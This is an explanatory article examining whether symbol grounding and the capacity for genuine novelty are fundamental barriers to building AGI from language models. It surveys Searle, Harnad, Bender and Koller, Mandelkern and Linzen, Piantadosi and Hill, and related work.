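# Symbol Grounding and Genuine Novelty as Possible Barriers to Artificial General Intelligence

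## What a fundamental barrier would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system with abilities roughly as broad as a human's, unlike a chess program or a translation tool, which does one job. The leading attempts to build it start from language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers hold that this approach cannot produce AGI, however much money and hardware developers put into it. They give two main reasons. One is the symbol grounding problem, the claim that the words a language model handles have no connection to the things they stand for. The other is the problem of novelty, the claim that a system that learns from examples can only rearrange what the examples contained.

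Each reason, if it holds, describes a fundamental barrier, meaning a limit that more data, computing power or ordinary engineering cannot remove for a class of systems. Anyone who claims such a barrier has to name the class, because an argument can be sound for a program that has only received text and not apply to the same program with a camera attached.

### How developers build these systems

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train it on existing text, where the next token is already known. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually followed, its error at that position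 is $-\log p$, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. The training algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and repeats this across a very large amount of text. To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities it has computed, adds it to the text, and computes again.

Nobody programs grammar or geography into a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science behind general-purpose AI, describes how neural networks form internal representations of patterns in their data because these help with the training task. A *text-only predictor* is a language model trained only to predict human-written text. Few leading products still fit that description, because developers now include pictures and sound in the first stage of training and add further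 stages after it.

One of those later stages is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever led to good scores. A verifier is any procedure that scores a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or an experiment. A *verifier-trained model* is a language model trained this way on problems whose outcomes can be checked. (Developers also reward answers that people prefer, which is a different signal.) In next-token training, the right answer is always what some author wrote, whereas a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if no one has written it before. But the checker can only reward attempts that the model makes, so a proof that the model is extremely unlikely to produce will in practice never earn a reward.

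Developers also connect models to other components, such as web browsers, stored files that serve as memory, programs to run, cameras and robot arms. A *world-connected model* is a language model with additions of this kind. The class is broad. A web search mostly returns more human text, a camera captures light from an object, and an experiment shows what happened when the system intervened. Some of these connections were still poor in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that general-purpose systems could not yet work with robotic parts well enough to do housework.

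The widest class is *any algorithm*, which includes every procedure a digital computer could carry out, even kinds of program nobody has thought of yet. An argument that succeeds for this class also covers every language model, with or without a verifier or a camera. An argument about text-only predictors does not extend to all algorithms.

### Definitions of general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and propose judging a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They would compare the system with a sample of adults across ten cognitive faculties. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather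 than the bare model, which makes the world-connected model the natural candidate.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) follows the same approach. It counts a system as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores this from 0 to 100% using test batteries that psychologists use on people. A definition by performance also doesn't have to require a body. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that in the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues drew up in 2023, physical interaction adds to a system's generality but isn't required for it.

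Such definitions leave room for a system that succeeds without understanding anything, and some authors accept that. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they base this on tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation up to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that accounts of intelligence are too broad if they include what calculators and chess programs do, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal is too broad because it includes pyrite. In his view, such accounts cannot distinguish intelligence from mimicry of it.

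Other definitions require more. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger includes defining and adjusting one's own goals in general intelligence. On his definition, the prospect of AGI depends on whether an algorithm can do that. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) likewise requires an autonomous agent that exploits its environment "on its own behalf". A system could pass every examination and prove new theorems and still fall short of this standard if its goals came from its makers.

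Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he considered, the claim held only under the performance-based one. It did not hold under three others, including the psychometric family and the one based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It could not be judged under the economic family without data on whether machines replace workers. He did the scoring alone, so the individual results carry limited weight, but that probably doesn't explain why they differ so much across families.

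If AGI is defined by performance, the claim that a system's words mean nothing to it is an objection only with a second premise, that such a system must fail at something people can do. Under Jaeger's definition, the objection doesn't need that premise, but it also doesn't imply that the system will fail at any particular task. Someone who argues from self-chosen goals that machines will never do some job has switched definitions, unless they show that the job requires such goals.

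### Four kinds of limit

People who say that machines cannot do a thing may have quite different limits in mind.

A logical impossibility is established by proof, so no later invention can overcome it. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936: no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to determine whether a great many particular programs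 stop.

Some limits are just as strict but hold only for one architecture or training method. For example, a text-only predictor cannot report an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, except by a lucky guess. No amount of older text would change this, but access to web search would remove the limit.

A problem is practically infeasible when a procedure for solving it exists but nobody has the resources to run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power for AI has been growing about tenfold a year, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.5, investment growing by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms contributing a factor of 3. If that continued, a task that needs a thousand times more computing power than is available today would become feasible in three years. But if the computing power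 a problem requires doubles with every element added to it, the same thousandfold growth allows only ten more elements, since $2^{10} = 1024$. A requirement that grows this quickly with the size of the problem can amount to a fundamental barrier even without a proof of impossibility.

Some limits are gaps that newer models are closing. On the scale of *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Yet both scored zero on one of the ten components, storing long-term memories. The lack of change may reflect a barrier or a feature that developers had not yet built, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Extrapolating the overall trend is also risky. Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, think it possible that progress continues without major blockers to the end of the decade, and equally possible that the current paradigm reaches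 its "natural" limits by then.

### An impossibility argument and a reply

The boldest claim of a barrier comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They hold that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, for today's neural networks and for any software that anyone might invent later. In simplified form, their argument runs:

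1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
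6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean a system like a turbulent fluid, whose behaviour depends on its history and surroundings in ways that averages do not capture. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They distinguish three kinds of impossibility: what present technology cannot do, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out. They place their claim in the third group, with the halting problem.

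William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, disputes that placement. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" (no known mathematics models complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no mathematics ever could). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first. They also hedge, referring to "existing" forms of mathematics and "known" types of model. The undecidability of the halting problem has a proof by contradiction, but they offer only a survey of failed attempts and the opinion of Feynman and Heisenberg that no breakthrough will come. Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most a practical impossibility with present techniques, and perhaps that statistical learning by neural networks will not be enough on its own.

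He also rejects the second premise. AI aims to reproduce what cognition achieves, and a system can do that without copying the human brain. Nor does it need a perfect model, since people also get by in a complex world with partial ones. This last point is somewhat unfair to Landgrebe and Smith, who define AGI by a degree of adequacy "at least similar to that of human beings", not perfection. Their third premise is demanding, though, because behaving competently is different from predicting how a particular competent system will behave. A weather simulation can produce recognisable weather even though it cannot predict the wind over one city six weeks ahead. Developers also built language models without a predictive theory of the brain.

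Rapaport is right on the most important charge, that the book contains no proof covering every possible algorithm. This does not show that AGI is possible, and he does not claim that it does. One of the book's arguments survives his criticism in a weaker form. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conversation varies so much that there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training data. If this claim is limited to systems that learn from examples, it does not depend on a theorem about complex systems. It is a version of the novelty problem, and evidence can count for or against it.

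### The two candidate barriers

Symbol grounding, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the connection that makes a symbol be about something for the system that uses it, without an outside interpreter. Proponents of the grounding barrier hold that a text-only predictor lacks this connection, because it processes a vast number of sentences containing the word "lemon" but receives no sensory input from lemons. In their view, the meaning in its output comes from human readers, who have encountered the things the words stand for. The argument applies most naturally to text-only predictors. A world-connected model receives signals that real lemons caused, so anyone extending the argument to it has to explain why those signals are not enough.

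The novelty barrier concerns where a system's ideas come from. Next-token training pushes a model toward the patterns of existing text, and critics infer that the model can combine and vary what people have already thought but cannot change the rules of a conceptual space, which Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity. This argument is harder to apply to verifier-trained models, because a proof checker can reward a step that appears in no training text. Some critics therefore extend the argument to all algorithms. They argue that a programmer fixes the basic terms in which a program represents problems, and that no run of the program can go beyond those terms.

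Authors often join the two barriers, with good reason. Any language model can print a string of letters that nobody has used before, but the string becomes a concept only when something determines what falls under it. A system that cannot tie its symbols to anything can therefore produce only new strings. In empirical science, observation or experiment usually provides the tie. In mathematics, a definition and a proof checker may provide it without a sensor, so a system could conceivably produce new mathematics without any contact with physical objects. Grounding also does not guarantee novelty, since a warehouse robot may connect its symbols to boxes and shelves perfectly well and never have a new idea.

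## What it means for a word to be grounded

Much of the discussion of grounding in AI starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle was arguing against the view that a computer would understand Chinese if its written answers matched those of a Chinese speaker. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) retells the experiment, in which Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of rules and baskets of tokens, each standing for a Chinese character. People outside pass in strings of characters. Searle knows no Chinese, so he tells the characters apart only by their shapes, follows the rules for those shapes, and passes other characters out. The rule book is a computer program written for a person to follow, and it is good enough that a Chinese speaker outside never suspects that he doesn't know the language.

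The argument has three steps:

1. If running this program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs it and does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the program is not enough, for a computer any more than for Searle.

The first premise comes from Searle's opponents, who held that a program does the same thing whatever hardware runs it. They usually reply that the man is only one part of the machine, and that the whole system of man, rules and tokens could understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still would not understand a word of Chinese. This answer assumes that the man would notice any understanding the memorised program produced, which Searle's critics do not grant.

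### A dictionary in an unknown language

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbols in a book have meaning only because readers supply it, and he thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer.

Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds only unknown characters, looks those up, finds more, and never learns what any word is about. Harnad thinks learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a first language, word frequencies and a good idea of what people tend to write about. Learning it this way as a first language, with no experience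 to draw on, seems impossible to him. He adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help either. Of these claims, this one bears most directly on text-only predictors, but he gives no separate argument for it.

Harnad's target is narrower than Searle's. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was concerned with understanding and doubted that any program could produce it, while Harnad asked only how symbols come to be about things and thought the problem had a solution. Harnad also said that, strictly, it is a problem for people who want to model human thinking. If symbol manipulation alone produced all the performance engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand intrinsic meaning.

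Harnad suspected that it would not. As evidence, he cited a kind of blunder common in programs of the time, which he took as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, then fail to account for a telephone staying in the room after someone hangs up. Better programs could refute his conjecture, but if AGI is defined by performance, lack of grounding is a barrier only if something like that conjecture is true.

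### Icons, categories and zebras

Harnad's proposed solution builds up from the senses in stages. An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of what an object projects onto the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A system can compare two such copies to judge whether two things look the same and how much they differ. But this is not enough to identify a horse, because horses cast endlessly many shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys.

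Identification requires a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things that might be confused with them. Most of these features must be learned. Harnad suggested that a neural network could find them if it received many icons along with feedback about their names. The name "horse" is then causally connected to horses through the senses and the learned features.

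A name starts to work as a symbol, rather than only a label, when the system can combine it with other names into descriptions. If a system has learned to recognise horses and stripes, the description "zebra = horse & stripes" lets it identify a zebra the first time it sees one, and "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". The features a system uses to recognise something need not be perfect. People who had identified gold by its yellow shine would have to find new features after discovering fool's gold, but "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out.

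Harnad proposed using neural networks to connect names to sensory input, but a text-only predictor has no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore raise the same problem for networks that compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of discrete symbols. A vector for "lemon" derived only from other tokens seems no more connected to actual lemons than the tokens were.

### Conversation and action

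The original Turing test, which Harnad calls T2, involves only written conversation. In his T3, a machine must also match what a person can do with things in the world, such as recognising, sorting and handling them, and its words must fit its actions. In *Language writ large* (2025), a written dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad argues that the Chinese Room refutes only the claim that passing T2 is enough for understanding. Searle can run a chatbot's program himself, because a program is the same whatever runs it. But seeing and grasping are physical processes, so he could not become a T3 robot by following its program. Searle thought his argument applied to robots too, because signals from a camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

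In the same dialogue Harnad describes two ways for a word to get its referent. In *direct sensorimotor grounding*, a learner finds out which features matter by acting and living with the results. He imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. By trial and error the castaway learns which features mark the edible ones, without needing any words. In *indirect verbal grounding*, someone who already knows tells the castaway which features to look for. This saves a great deal of poisoning, but it works only if the castaway already knows what the words for those features refer to. (Harnad applies all of this only to content words like "cat". A function word such as "if" has no referent, and one can learn its use from the patterns of language.)

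A verbal explanation works only if the listener has already grounded the words in it, so the first words must be grounded directly. Harnad concludes that a text-only model has neither direct nor indirect grounding, because indirect grounding builds on directly grounded words and the model has none. The model can still explain a new word to a human reader, as a printed dictionary can, because the reader has already grounded the words in the explanation.

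If the argument is sound, it applies to any program that only takes in and puts out symbols, including text-only predictors. Training with a proof checker would not change much, since the checker's verdict is another symbol. A possible exception is a word for something inside the computer, such as a file, which a program can find and alter directly. The argument does not extend to every machine that runs an algorithm. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post, Harnad says that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided its abilities came near human scale. That is a high bar for the whole system, but he also says that "apples" is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples. By that standard, a fruit-picking robot seems to have made a start on grounding the word.

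### The smallest set of words to ground

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne, Harnad and colleagues, 2008) turns the question of how many words need direct grounding into a problem in graph theory. It assumes that a learner must know every word in a definition to learn a new word from it. The made-up seven-word dictionary below illustrates this, treating function words and other small words as already known.

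| Word | Definition | Words the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | cold |
| cold | not hot | hot |
| water | what ice becomes when hot | ice, hot |
| ice | what water becomes when cold | water, cold |
| steam | what water becomes when very hot | water, hot |
| sleet | ice mixed with water | ice, water |
| fog | cold steam | cold, steam |

A learner who starts with nothing can't learn any of these words. Suppose she learns "hot" by touching a stove. She can then work out "cold", but she gets no further, because "water" and "ice" each require the other. If she has also handled ice, these two directly grounded words are enough for her to learn the other five, starting with "cold" and "water", then "steam" and "sleet", and finally "fog".

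The dictionary can be drawn as a graph in which each word is a point and an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it helps define. The arrows form two closed loops, one between "hot" and "cold" and the other between "water" and "ice". The loops have no word in common, so the learner needs at least two words, one from each. In graph theory, a set of points that includes at least one from every loop is called a *feedback vertex set*, and the smallest such set is the minimum feedback vertex set. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that the sets of words from which a learner can reach a whole dictionary are exactly the feedback vertex sets of its graph.

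For the first half of the proof, suppose that a loop contains no grounded word. To learn any word in the loop, the learner must already know the word before it, because that word is part of the definition. She can't learn any of them first, so she never learns any of them.

If the grounded words include one from every loop, the learner can learn all the other words from their definitions. From any unknown word, she can move to an unknown word in its definition, then to an unknown word in that word's definition, and so on. She can't return to a word she has already visited, because that would be a loop with no grounded word. The dictionary is finite, so her path must end at a word whose definition contains only known words. She can learn that word and repeat the procedure until no unknown words remain.

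There can be more than one smallest set. In the example, either word from the first loop works with either word from the second, which gives four minimum sets. They all lie within what Blondin Massé and colleagues call the grounding kernel, the words left after repeatedly removing every word that defines no other remaining word. Removing "sleet" and "fog", and then "steam", leaves a kernel of four words.

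Finding a minimum set is much harder in a real dictionary because the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large graph. Harnad reports that the kernel is about a tenth of an ordinary dictionary and that a minimum set has roughly 1,000 words. These figures depend on simplifications. According to *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025), the earlier studies used only the first definition of each content word. Blondin Massé and colleagues also concede that people often understand a definition without knowing every word in it. Harnad warns that a minimum set is not a list of the words a child learns first, because lexicographers write dictionaries for adults.

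The theorem shows that a learner who relies on definitions must get some words another way, but not that the other way must involve the senses. Blondin Massé and colleagues believe that it does, but in their analysis they assume some initial grounding. The theorem also doesn't settle the case of a text-only predictor, which learns from word patterns across whole texts instead of looking up one definition at a time. Harnad's view that those patterns leave the model in the same circle needs separate support.

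### No borrowed meanings

Grounding can look easy when a programmer has already linked the words to what they refer to. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote in 1968, followed typed instructions to move blocks around in a simulated world. It responded correctly to "red" and "block" because Winograd had written code that tied those words to features of the simulation.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed the *zero semantical commitment condition* to exclude such cases in their 2005 review of fifteen years of attempted solutions. A system that meets it may not start with built-in meanings or receive them from someone else who already has them. It may have any other resources, including computation, perception and the ability to act.

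Harnad's own proposal has trouble meeting the condition. His network learns to recognise horses from feedback about their names, which has to come from someone who already knows what "horse" means. His castaway comes closer to meeting it, because a poisonous mushroom makes him ill whether or not anyone has a word for it. But a very strict reading of the condition would also exclude much of what children learn from their parents. It seems more reasonable to let a teacher supply the conventional name for a category that the learner can already pick out.

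### Five kinds of grounding

AI researchers also use "grounding" for several things that neither Searle nor Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the term, and the table applies each to the word "red" as used by a woman blind from birth.

| Kind | What the word is connected to | "Red" for a woman blind from birth |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing or property itself | Apparently present, since she can be right or wrong about which shirt is red |
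| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of sensations and movements | No visual link, though she may link it to the taste of a ripe tomato |
| Relational | Other words | Present: red is a colour, closer to orange than to green |
| Communicative | An understanding that speakers reach together | Present: she and a sighted friend can settle which shirt she means |
| Epistemic | A store of information | Present: she can look up the wavelength of red light |

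Her case suggests that a word can refer to a property its user has never sensed. Harnad can accept this. In his 2023 post, he argues that blind people ground what others tell them about colour in their own direct experience through other senses. A text-only model has no such experience, so in his view the comparison with blind people does not show that its words are grounded.

The word "quark" shows why other kinds of grounding cannot replace the referential kind. Nobody has seen or touched a quark, so physicists have no sensory image of one, only readings from instruments. They do have a network of related words, textbooks full of facts and a shared usage. Eighteenth-century chemists had all of that for "phlogiston", a substance they thought burning materials released, but it did not exist. Unlike "phlogiston", "quark" is connected to real particles, which affect the results of experiments.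 Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations could be consistent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits the world. Shared usage and stored facts have the same problem because they consist of further representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, criticises their work but agrees that only referential grounding matters here.

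More controversially, they say the same of sensorimotor grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movement of a hand patting a head. But it would have learned only from recordings of people's contact with dogs, just as a language model learns from what people wrote. They conclude that a system can have any amount of sensorimotor grounding and still lack referential grounding.

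This counts against a theory that links between representations inside a system are enough, but Harnad requires a capacity to recognise and handle dogs, which the imagined network does not have. He replied in 2023 that symbol grounding had always been about referents. So both sides require a connection to the thing itself but disagree about what provides it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think causes and history do, and they argue that some models trained on text already have the right kind of connection.

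Some accounts of grounding draw on philosophical theories of how a brain state can be about something. These theories require more than a causal link, because smoke carries information about fire without representing it for anyone. The system must also use the information, and selection or learning must have given the state a function that it can fail to perform. For example, certain nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to edges because evolution selected them for that, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without a fire is not an error.

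The two accounts can conflict. Someone who grew up with horses and later lost all her senses and the ability to move can no longer recognise or handle a horse, yet it would be strange to say that her thoughts about horses are no longer about them. Harnad could answer that her earlier dealings with horses still count, but then he would be relying partly on history too.

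## Whether training on text leaves words without meaning

The case against text-only predictors has four premises:

1. In training, the model receives only linguistic form, which means strings of tokens.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
4. General intelligence requires a grasp of that relation.

If the first three premises are true, a text-only predictor never learns what its words mean. If the fourth is also true, this is a barrier to AGI. Specialists disagree even about the first step. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

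### An octopus on a telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for the first three premises in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. When someone asks a friend to open the window, the intent concerns a window, which is not part of language.

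In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, but it has learned how B responds to good news and can reply that the idea is great. A may well be satisfied, because she reads a meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks A and she telegraphs that she has some sticks and needs a weapon, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it doesn't know what a person can do with sticks.

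The story assumes the first premise. The definition of meaning supplies the second and determines how much remains to be shown for the third. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning concerns the relation between language and a reality outside it, a system that encounters only language has no access to that reality.

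But people often learn about things they cannot observe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the octopus to scientists who infer microscopic causes from visible patterns. An octopus that received something like Wikipedia over the cable could form hypotheses about what sort of world produces such text, and those hypotheses might connect its symbols to that world. The paper offers this as a possibility and takes no firm view on what the octopus in the original story can represent.

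*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) points out that the octopus would be left with a practically infinite number of theories that fit the conversation unless it preferred simple ones. Looking for words that come and go with the tides, which the octopus also feels, could help it choose. But the tides are an observation from outside the text, so using them gives up the first premise and leaves the third untouched. The paper's classroom questions therefore also ask whether π could play a similar role without any shared observation. It plausibly could, because an octopus that knew some geometry might recognise the number from the calculations around it. This would help the octopus understand talk about mathematics much more than talk about coconuts.

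### Meaning borrowed from the writers

Anyone who accepts the first three premises has to explain why models so often give correct answers. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) answer that the people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to things. These writers did this by perceiving and handling those things, and by belonging to communities in which speakers must justify what they say. On the paper's account, a model learns facts about writing, such as that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and so gets around the grounding problem without solving it.

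They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. Let $h$ be a person's situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. On the human route, she consults reliable text, interprets it and arrives at a set of propositions, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. On the model's route, she types a prompt, the model produces an output, and she interprets that, which gives $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model's answer is sound if

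$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

so that it contains nothing the human route would not have supported. Anything extra is a hallucination. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved travellers that the airline did not have. The answer would have been unsound even if the chatbot had stated the real policy alongside the invented one.

The same mathematics picks out a source of error that has nothing to do with grounding. Suppose one person in London and another in New York both type "When do the clocks change?" If $p(h)$ is the prompt a person types in situation $h$, the only propositions that are safe for everyone who types the prompt $c$ are those common to all their situations:

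$$\bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c} P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

A date that is right for London may be wrong for New York, and a human clerk who received the same message would have the same problem.

Floridi and colleagues express this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, and no such arrow starts from the model. They say this shows formally that the model lacks grounding, but they assumed as much when they left the arrow out. Someone who thinks a model's internal states keep track of Paris would include one. The formalism defines error precisely, but the claim about grounding rests on the accompanying philosophical arguments.

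They extend the claim to models with cameras and to robots, because an image file or a sensor reading is just another representation. They appeal to experience to distinguish humans from these systems, since human eyes also send signals to the brain. They concede that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently sophisticated connection through sensors and movement could count as grounding.

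### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) dispute the first premise. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants' trail is meaningless and so is neither true nor false.

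Suppose that Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a one-line article containing that mistake. He has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. His one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet his message is a false statement about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

According to externalism, a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, a name refers to a particular person because of the name's history. Speakers passed it along in a chain that goes back to that person. Deference to experts can also determine what a word refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when they call an elm a beech they say something false, so "beech" still means beeches when they use it.

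The words in a model's training text have such histories. If a model learned from the same article and printed the same sentence, its lack of experience with Peano would be no reason to treat its "Peano" differently from Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether models have such an intention, and they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

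They also ask a narrower question than Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and things. A word can refer to a thing even if the system that prints it has learned nothing about that relation. They do not settle whether the model itself refers to anything when it uses the word. Floridi and colleagues could therefore accept that "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris and still insist, as they do, that "inheritance is not possession". Luke inherited his reference too, but on Harnad's account he has grounded many other words, and through them he understands that Peano was a person.

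Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept him as a member of their speech community. He is about as close as a person could come to a text-only predictor. But he also has a human brain and apparently wants to leave, and it is hard to say how much these facts influence people's willingness to accept him.

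### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise. Some meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", have no referent. "Postage stamp" does have referents, but they don't seem to determine the concept. A country could make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People would still call these things stamps if senders paid for them and attached them to letters for delivery. The concept seems to depend on its links to payment, letters and delivery.

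Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. The equation $f = m \cdot a$, for example, does not exactly define force, mass or acceleration, but it relates them, and people can think with it even if they have little idea what mass physically is. Text is full of such relations, so a model can learn many of them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They admit that the octopus lacks another part, what a coconut looks like, but they compare it to people who do not know that water is H₂O. Those people still have a concept of water, even though they could not identify it by its chemistry.

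They also give a reason to doubt the third premise. Text reflects how people use their concepts, much as the moon's movement reflects gravity, and a learner can sometimes work back from an effect to its cause. They cite a result about dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to fixed rules. Suppose that several quantities describe such a system but an observer can record only one, $x$. The observer can use successive readings, $x(t)$, $x(t+\tau)$ and $x(t+2\tau)$, as the coordinates of a point and plot these points for many times $t$. Under suitable conditions, the resulting shape has the same essential geometry as the path of the whole system. Nobody has shown that language and thought meet those conditions, but the result does show that intuition is a poor guide to how much a learner can recover from limited data.

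Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts get their roles partly from bodily experience and social practice, so a model that copies the relations between concepts has only "shadows" of meaning. This is an objection to the claim that a model's concepts are just like a person's, which Piantadosi and Hill do not make. A more serious problem is that a consistent network of concepts may fit nothing in the world, as "phlogiston" showed. Conceptual role explains the meaning of "postage stamp" better than it explains how "coconut" comes to refer to coconuts.

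Some philosophers try to close this gap with structure. If a network arranges its representations of cities the way the cities are arranged on Earth, the match might help make those representations about the cities. This would be a way to connect a representation to the world besides causal or informational links. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most forceful for readers who assume those links are the only way.

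### Functions and norms

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning needs a connection to the world, but dispute the third premise. As the previous section explained, theories of representation usually require a causal link and a function established by selection or learning. A text-only predictor has an indirect causal link, since things affect people, people write about those things, and the writing shapes the network. It is less clear that its internal states have the function of tracking anything except words, because next-token training rewards only predicting text.

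Reinforcement learning from human feedback may change this. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If they prefer true answers, training favours internal states partly because those states help the model describe the world correctly. A state that leads to a false answer has then failed at its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model can have states that are about the world even without a camera or a body, though they do not claim that it understands anything.

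This reply depends on the people who give the feedback. If they reward answers that only sound true, the states may acquire the function of producing convincing answers. These people also know what the words mean, so a strict reading of the zero semantical commitment condition would rule out their help. A model trained this way is also no longer a text-only predictor, because their judgments add information that the original text did not contain.

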